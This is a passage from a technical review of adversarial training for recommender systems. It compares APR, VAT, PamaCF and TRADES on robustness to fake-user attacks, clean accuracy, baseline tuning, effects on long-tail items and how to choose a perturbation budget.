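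Mao and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training would stop such an attack, and existing results are not enough to tell. A smaller attack should shift the embeddings less, which should make it easier to defend against. But this attack reaches people without a large shift, and APR and PamaCF have mostly been tested against hundreds of fake users at once. A test with five accounts would also need many targets and many runs, because a difference of four people is easily hidden by the variation between them.

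### What a live service can add

Cheng and colleagues observe that researchers have no data on real fraudulent users and have to simulate them, so a defence that works in the laboratory may not protect a live service. An experiment on a live service could help if it tests that protection.

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020) at Walmart Labs report running online experiments with a recommender trained in a min-max game. The opponent in the game was the exposure mechanism rather than a malicious attacker. This mechanism had decided which products each customer saw, and therefore which ones they could click on.

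The standard correction divides the loss on each record by the probability that the customer saw the item, so a record with a probability of 0.1 counts ten times. The true probability is usually unknown, since it depends on the previous recommender, special offers and advertising. Xu and colleagues therefore train a second recommender to choose the probabilities that make the first one's loss as large as possible, with a penalty for moving too far from the mechanism that produced the data. If the second recommender lowers a probability from 0.1 to 0.05, the record counts twenty times.

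A live experiment of this kind shows that a company can train a recommender against an opponent and deploy it, and it measures how customers respond. Because the opponent only changes the weight of existing records and never adds false ones, the experiment cannot show that the recommender resists fake users. Customers' clicks also measure the quality of the recommendations, so if nobody attacked the service during the experiment, they would look much the same whether or not the recommender could resist an attack.

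Xu and colleagues point out that past clicks depend on what the old recommender showed, so an offline test on those clicks can favour a new model that resembles the old one. This weakens offline tests of any defence, though it affects the ordinary hit ratio and NDCG more than the target hit ratio, which counts the lists the target item appears in and doesn't use clicks.

A platform could test its resistance without exposing customers to the attack by adding fake users to a private copy of its data and training its recommender on that copy as usual. The test could include the account checks, bot detection and timing checks that Mao and colleagues list as missing from their experiments. The fake users would still be simulated, but the platform would use its real filters and recommender, and it would calculate the target hit ratio over its actual customers.

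## What the defence costs or adds in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on clean (unaltered) images. On CIFAR10, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues lowered clean accuracy from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Most recommender papers instead report that adversarial training improves both resistance to attacks and recommendation accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues designed PamaCF partly to explain this contrast. The findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because image researchers set the perturbation budget by what an attacker could do, while recommender researchers have mostly chosen whichever budget gives the best clean accuracy. Some of the reported gains also depend on poorly tuned baselines.

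### Why image classifiers lose accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each sample has a label of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of μ times the label, where μ is small. With 10,000 weak features and μ = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51 per cent of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the average.

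An attacker who can shift every feature by 2μ, here 0.06, can move the mean of a positive sample's weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes them look exactly like those of a negative sample. A classifier that averages the weak features is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same shift hardly affects the reliable feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95 per cent of the time, attacked or not. Adversarial training favours the second classifier, which is about five percentage points less accurate on clean data.

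A better classifier can't avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error δ has an accuracy under attack of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 per cent.

This follows from counting errors in 1,000 samples. The reliable feature is wrong in 50 of them. A classifier with 1 per cent error makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50, or 80 per cent of the cases where the two kinds disagree. The attacker reverses the weak features in the other 950 samples, which creates the same disagreement, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them, or 190, right. In the original 50, every feature now points to the wrong label, so the classifier gets those wrong too.

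More training data would not help, because the bound applies to any classifier. The bound shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it does not show that photographs have features like these.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Hongyang Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) divides the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of samples that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. The ordinary CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 4.8 per cent and a boundary error of 91.7 per cent under PGD. Adversarial training raised the natural error to 12.7 per cent and lowered the boundary error to 41.5 per cent.

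The training method TRADES lets the user weigh natural error against boundary error. It minimises the ordinary loss on the clean sample plus a weight times the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed samples. On CIFAR10, a weight of 1 gave 88.6 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 49.1 per cent under a 20-step attack. A weight of 6 gave 84.9 and 56.6 per cent. The higher weight therefore added 3.7 points of natural error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error.

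This weight works differently from λ in APR. APR's perturbed loss still rewards ranking items in the right order, so it can replace the ordinary loss. The second term in TRADES only penalises disagreement between two outputs, so it is zero for a model that gives every picture the same output. A very large weight would therefore ruin the classifier.

Larger networks and artificial training pictures have since reduced errors on both clean and attacked pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR10 network with about 94 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 74 per cent under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifiers were close to 100 per cent on clean pictures by then, so the robust network was still around six points less accurate on them.

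### The gains reported for recommenders

He and colleagues compared APR with a control, a second copy of the same matrix-factorisation model that they continued training with BPR alone. The extra BPR training changed accuracy little. On Yelp, APR raised the hit ratio at 100 from 0.1721 to 0.1885, so about 420 more of the 25,677 users had their held-out business in the top 100. Across three data sets, two scores and two list lengths, the gain averaged 11.2 per cent and ranged from about 6 per cent on Pinterest to 19 per cent on Gowalla. Matrix factorisation trained with APR also did 2.9 per cent better on average than NeuMF, a neural recommender that had beaten matrix factorisation trained with BPR.

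The 2024 experiments on VAT and PamaCF repeated the comparison with newer methods. The table gives recall at 20 followed by NDCG at 20, both in per cent, on data without fake users. The experiments hid a fifth of each user's history, and recall at 20 is the share of those hidden items that appear in the user's top 20 recommendations. Zhang and colleagues call recall the hit ratio in the VAT paper.

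| Data and recommender | Ordinary | APR | SharpCF | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, MF | 11.35 / 7.16 | 13.06 / 10.65 | 13.20 / 10.02 | 13.42 / 10.86 | 13.48 / 10.94 |
| Yelp2018, MF | 3.76 / 2.97 | 4.09 / 3.20 | 3.93 / 3.11 | 4.11 / 3.23 | 4.18 / 3.29 |
| MIND, MF | 1.20 / 0.68 | 1.22 / 0.68 | – | 1.26 / 0.71 | 1.30 / 0.73 |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 12.54 / 8.27 | 12.71 / 9.50 | – | – | 13.18 / 10.28 |
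| Gowalla, NeurMF | 9.93 / 6.74 | 10.02 / 6.92 | – | – | 10.26 / 7.06 |

Every adversarial method matched or beat ordinary training on clean data. For matrix factorisation on Gowalla, the differences are far larger than the spread between runs, which is about 0.1. For NeurMF, the spread in recall is about 0.3, so APR's gain of 0.09 cannot be distinguished from variation between runs.

VAT and PamaCF improve on APR by much less than APR improves on ordinary training. VAT's recall was 2.8 per cent higher than APR's on Gowalla, 0.4 per cent higher on Yelp2018 and 3.8 per cent higher on MIND. The argument for VAT was that giving every user the same budget harms users whom no attack would reach. APR gives every user the same budget and still improved average accuracy, so any such harm must have been smaller than the benefit to other users.

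PamaCF's main reported gain in recall, 13.84 per cent over the undefended recommender, is an average across both clean and attacked data. On clean data alone, its three gains with matrix factorisation average 12.8 per cent.

Later experiments did not confirm SharpCF's lead over APR. Chen and colleagues report that SharpCF improved on BPR by an average of 18.1 per cent and on APR by 6.82 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, its recall on Gowalla was 1 per cent higher than APR's but its NDCG was 6 per cent lower, and on Yelp2018 it did worse than APR on both measures. They also found its training unstable with LightGCN and on MIND, so they left those results out.

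### A proof for a recommender with one item

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adversarial training beats ordinary training in a simplified recommender with one item, which each user has rated +1 or −1. Each user's embedding u starts as a draw from a normal distribution with mean rū and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where r is the user's rating and ū is a vector common to all users. The item's embedding v starts as the average of ru over all users. The recommender predicts a positive rating if the inner product u·v is positive. The loss is the negative of the sum of the margins r(u·v) over all users, so it keeps falling however large the margins become.

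The first theorem considers two copies of this recommender that have trained for the same number of ordinary epochs. If one copy then trains for another ordinary epoch and the other for an adversarial epoch, the adversarially trained copy has the lower error. The theorem requires the length of ū to be much greater than σ, and ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. The second theorem extends the result to data with fake users, as long as the entries of their embeddings are bounded. The third and fourth theorems bound how much the error falls from one adversarial epoch to the next. Both bounds rise with ε up to its limit, which is why PamaCF gives each user the largest budget that user can tolerate.

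The proof of the first theorem depends on how a user's embedding changes in one epoch:

- Ordinary training: u + η r v
- Adversarial training: (1 − ηλε/‖u‖) u + η(1 + λ) r v

If ε is zero, there is no attack, but the factor 1 + λ remains. With λ = 1, the "adversarial" step is an ordinary step at twice the learning rate, and according to the proof, it still has the lower error.

The perturbation itself adds little at typical settings. With η = 0.1, λ = 1, ε = 0.5 and an embedding of length 1, the adversarial step gives 0.95u + 0.2rv, which points in the same direction as u + 0.2105rv. In this model, training only stretches the item's embedding, so the prediction depends only on this direction. An ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.2105 would therefore give the same predictions. Doubling the loss raises the effective learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2, and the perturbation adds the remaining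 0.0105.

The theorem also concerns error on the ratings used in training. Each step moves a user towards an item if she liked it and away if she didn't, so a larger step always reduces this error. But a platform wants to predict what users will choose next, and a larger step can make the model overfit. The theorem therefore shows that adversarial training fits known ratings in fewer epochs, not that it gives better recommendations.

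Comparing models after the same number of epochs does favour a larger step, at least in this simplified recommender, but the experiments on real data suggest that APR's gains have another cause. When He and colleagues kept λ at 1 and set ε below 0.1, the loss was still doubled but there was almost no attack, and the model improved only slightly on BPR. Their optimiser may have cancelled the doubling, but then the larger step can't explain the gain at ε = 0.5 either. PamaCF's accuracy also rose with its shared budget ρ while λ stayed fixed, and was best with ρ between 0.7 and 0.9.

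The theorem's limit on ε is too loose to help in choosing a budget. With the settings above, it allows any ε below 10, which is ten times the length of the embedding, and a smaller learning rate raises the limit further. But APR's accuracy on real data collapses at budgets not far above 1.

### Whether the baselines were well tuned

A gain over ordinary training means little if the ordinary model was badly trained, and the PamaCF results suggest that it may have been. The table gives each recommender's NDCG at 20 on Gowalla, in per cent, on clean data and on data with fake users.

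| Recommender | Clean | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF, no defence | 7.16 | 7.20 | 7.11 | 8.17 | 8.19 |
| MF, PamaCF | 10.94 | 10.84 | 10.82 | 10.93 | 11.06 |
| LightGCN, no defence | 8.27 | 8.26 | 8.28 | 10.10 | 10.25 |
| LightGCN, PamaCF | 10.28 | 10.15 | 10.12 | 10.20 | 10.34 |

The DP attack appears to improve the undefended recommenders, raising NDCG by 14 per cent for matrix factorisation and 22 per cent for LightGCN. Adding fake users equal to 1 per cent of the genuine ones is unlikely to produce such gains. PamaCF scored about the same on all five versions of the data, so the fake users did not make the data easier to learn from. For matrix factorisation, recall fell from 11.35 to 10.72 per cent while NDCG rose, so the model changed in some other way. The most likely explanation is that the undefended models had different training settings, or stopped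 training at a different point, in the DP and Rev experiments.

The size of the gain depends considerably on the baseline. With LightGCN, PamaCF's NDCG is 24 per cent higher than the undefended model's on clean data but only 1 per cent higher under the DP and Rev attacks. With matrix factorisation, the advantage shrinks from 53 to about 34 per cent. APR's gain with LightGCN becomes a loss under the Rev attack, where its NDCG is 9.53 per cent, compared with 10.25 per cent without a defence.

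Published results for ordinary models suggest that even the better baselines were weak. *LightGCN* (2020) reports a recall of 18.30 per cent and an NDCG of 15.54 per cent on Gowalla data with the same numbers of users, places and visits. The undefended LightGCN in the PamaCF experiments reached only 12.54 and 8.27 per cent. For plain matrix factorisation, the revised version of *Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2019) reports 12.91 and 11.09 per cent on Gowalla, and 4.33 and 3.54 per cent on Yelp2018. PamaCF beats only the Gowalla recall among these four figures. The papers may have split the data into training and test sets differently, so small differences mean little, but this is unlikely to explain why LightGCN's recall was nearly a third lower in the PamaCF experiments.

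Poor BPR baselines are a wider problem in recommender research. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) compared public implementations with the original method and found departures that lowered performance by as much as 50 per cent. With careful tuning, BPR came close to the best current methods and beat them on some data sets. On the Million Song Dataset, its NDCG at 100 was 10 per cent higher than that of Mult-VAE, a well-regarded neural recommender. They did not test adversarial training, but the differences they found are at least as large as the gain usually claimed for APR.

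The original APR comparison is sounder in this respect, because both copies start from the same BPR model and He and colleagues tuned the baseline's learning rate and L2 penalty. APR still had two extra settings to tune, ε and λ, though the same values worked on all three data sets. The fairest test would be to give BPR as many tuning runs as the adversarial method, and to include a run with λ = 1 and ε = 0 to measure the effect of the larger step.

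### What happens to less popular items

Average accuracy can also rise in a way that disadvantages items few people know. In *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) analysed how often training raises or lowers an item's score. They call the most popular fifth of items the short head and the rest the long tail.

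For each triple, BPR raises the chosen item's score and lowers the unchosen item's. Items are chosen in proportion to their popularity, but BPR draws the unchosen ones evenly from the catalogue. In the Amazon data, the short head makes up about 20 per cent of the catalogue but receives 57 per cent of the ratings. Out of 100 triples, a short-head item is therefore the chosen one in about 57 and the unchosen one in about 20. If every change in score were the same size, the short head would have about 37 more increases than decreases, and the long tail the reverse.

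After a few epochs of BPR on Amazon, the strength of a push (one minus the sigmoid of the margin) was below 0.01 for more than 85 per cent of the triples, so the imbalance had little effect by then. APR restores its effect because the attack keeps shrinking the margins. Even after 100 epochs of APR, the push from the perturbed loss was below 0.1 for fewer than 10 per cent of the triples.

This argument is based on the number of pushes and leaves out their effect on the final ranking, so it explains why APR could favour popular items but doesn't prove that it must. Anelli and colleagues then measured lists of 50 items on Amazon and on ML100K, a small set of film ratings.

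| Measure | Amazon, BPR | Amazon, APR | ML100K, BPR | ML100K, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG at 50 | 0.0656 | 0.0687 | 0.1222 | 0.1260 |
| Novelty | 6.04 | 5.68 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| Coverage (% of items in any list) | 99.4 | 90.6 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Long-tail items per list | 17.7 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Average popularity of listed items | 106.6 | 131.3 | 176.6 | 177.3 |

On Amazon, APR raised NDCG by 4.6 per cent but lowered novelty by 6 per cent and coverage by 9 per cent. Novelty is higher when fewer people already know the recommended items. About 220 of the 2,549 products no longer appeared in anyone's list, and a typical list lost between three and four long-tail items. On ML100K, NDCG rose by 3.2 per cent with almost no side effects. Anelli and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from Amazon's sparser data, but two data sets are too few to confirm this.

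Favouring popular items can itself raise measured accuracy, because most of the hidden test items are popular. But this can't explain the whole gain. When He and colleagues recommended the most popular places to every Gowalla user, the hit ratio at 100 was only 0.156, compared with 0.507 for BPR and 0.576 for APR. An evaluator can measure how much popularity contributes by calculating the gain separately for short-head and long-tail test items. If the long-tail score falls while the average rises, the improvement has come at the expense of sellers of obscure items.

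### Does less overfitting explain the gain?

The usual explanation is that small perturbations stop the model from fitting noise in its training data, while large ones obscure the real pattern. APR's accuracy rises and then falls as ε increases, which fits this explanation. He and colleagues also found that APR helped less when the embeddings were short, which fits too, because a model with fewer parameters has less room to overfit. APR with 32 numbers per embedding beat BPR with 64 on all three data sets.

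If overfitting is the cause, APR should also help less when each item has more data. The table compares the number of recorded interactions per item with APR's gain over BPR for matrix factorisation.

| Experiment and data | Interactions per item | Score | Gain from APR |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Gowalla | 24 | Hit ratio at 100 | 13.6% |
| He and colleagues, Yelp | 28 | Hit ratio at 100 | 9.5% |
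| He and colleagues, Pinterest | 151 | Hit ratio at 100 | 5.6% |
| VAT experiments, Gowalla | 25 | Recall at 20 | 15.0% |
| VAT experiments, Yelp2018 | 41 | Recall at 20 | 8.8% |
| VAT experiments, MIND | 571 | Recall at 20 | 1.2% |
| Anelli and colleagues, Amazon | 30 | Recall at 50 | 2.6% |
| Anelli and colleagues, ML100K | 59 | Recall at 50 | 2.5% |

The first two experiments show the expected pattern, but the third doesn't. APR gained only 2.6 per cent on Amazon, which has 30 interactions per item, far less than it gained on Yelp, which has 28 interactions per item. The data sets differ in many other ways, and the tuning of the baseline probably matters too.

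Another possible explanation is that BPR stops improving because most of its triples come to produce very small updates, and APR helps by making those triples difficult again. He and colleagues controlled for the number of epochs, but a thousand more epochs of very small updates aren't equivalent to a thousand epochs of large ones. On Yelp and Gowalla, BPR's accuracy levelled off instead of falling, which fits this explanation at least as well as overfitting. Training BPR with harder unchosen items, ones the model already ranks highly, would also restore the larger updates without adversarial perturbations. If BPR trained that way matched APR, the perturbations would not be needed for accuracy.

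Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on images when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the ordinary network became more accurate than the adversarially trained one. A recommender with two dozen interactions per place is closer to the first situation, so its gain is consistent with the loss on large image collections.

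Much of the remaining difference comes from how researchers choose the budget, ε. He and colleagues picked ε by clean validation accuracy. Researchers who do this can choose an ε near zero if larger values hurt, so the loss of accuracy they report will rarely be much above zero. Image researchers who test against a fixed change of 8 in each colour value can't reduce the budget in this way. Recommenders also lose accuracy when the attack determines the budget, as UAT-MC showed.

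The bound of Tsipras and colleagues also depends on features of a fixed size, so it doesn't limit a recommender whose embeddings can grow. It doesn't apply to fake users either, because they alter the training data rather than the test inputs.

### Choosing a budget from the trade-off

A platform can choose how to trade accuracy against protection by training at several budgets and plotting the results. The horizontal axis shows attack success, such as the target hit ratio at 50 with a number of fake users an attacker could afford. The vertical axis shows clean accuracy, such as NDCG at 10 on validation data. Each budget gives one point, averaged over several runs, with error bars showing the spread across runs.

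The plot should start with a carefully tuned ordinary model. Otherwise, a defence may seem to lose no accuracy only because the model it is compared with is weak. The trainer then adds four or five budgets, from one that barely changes the model to one that clearly harms it, and records each as a fraction of the average embedding length, keeping λ fixed at first. In the PamaCF experiments, raising λ above 1 gave little extra protection against most attacks and gradually lowered accuracy.

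Most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments took several hours on one graphics card. Testing ten budgets with five runs each, on clean data and under four attacks, would take 250 such runs. Testing four budgets with three runs each, on clean data and under only the strongest attack, would take 24, and the trainer can then add budgets where the curve bends.

A practitioner can discard any budget that another beats on both axes. If the differences between budgets are smaller than the error bars, she should treat those budgets as tied. The choice among the remaining budgets depends on how much an attack would harm the platform.

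When an attack spoils everyone's recommendations, the accuracy lost on clean data and the accuracy gained under attack can be measured in the same unit, and the best choice of ε depends on how often attacks happen. For Yuan and colleagues' auto-encoder on MovieLens, training with ε = 1, 7 and 15 gave hit ratios of 0.597, 0.585 and 0.569 on clean data, and 0.453, 0.537 and 0.551 under attack. If the system is under attack for a share q of the time, its average hit ratio is (1 − q) times the clean figure plus q times the attacked one. This average is highest with ε = 1 when q is below 12.5 per cent, with ε = 7 between 12.5 and about 53 per cent, and with ε = 15 above that. The same calculation works for a real platform, but it would need different hit ratios because no outsider can perturb the decoder as this test did.

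An attack that promotes one item hardly changes average accuracy, so this formula would assign almost no value to stopping it. For such attacks, the platform can instead set a minimum accuracy, for example an NDCG no more than 1 per cent below the tuned ordinary model's, and choose the budget with the lowest attack success among those that meet it. It can also set a minimum number of long-tail items in each list, since a model may meet the accuracy minimum by recommending popular items more often.

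The chosen point will look slightly better than it is, because the trainer picked it partly for results that were due to chance in the validation data. She should measure it again on test users, target items and fake users not used in the choice. If the platform later changes its recommender, embedding length or optimiser, the old ε no longer means the same thing, and she has to draw the curve again.
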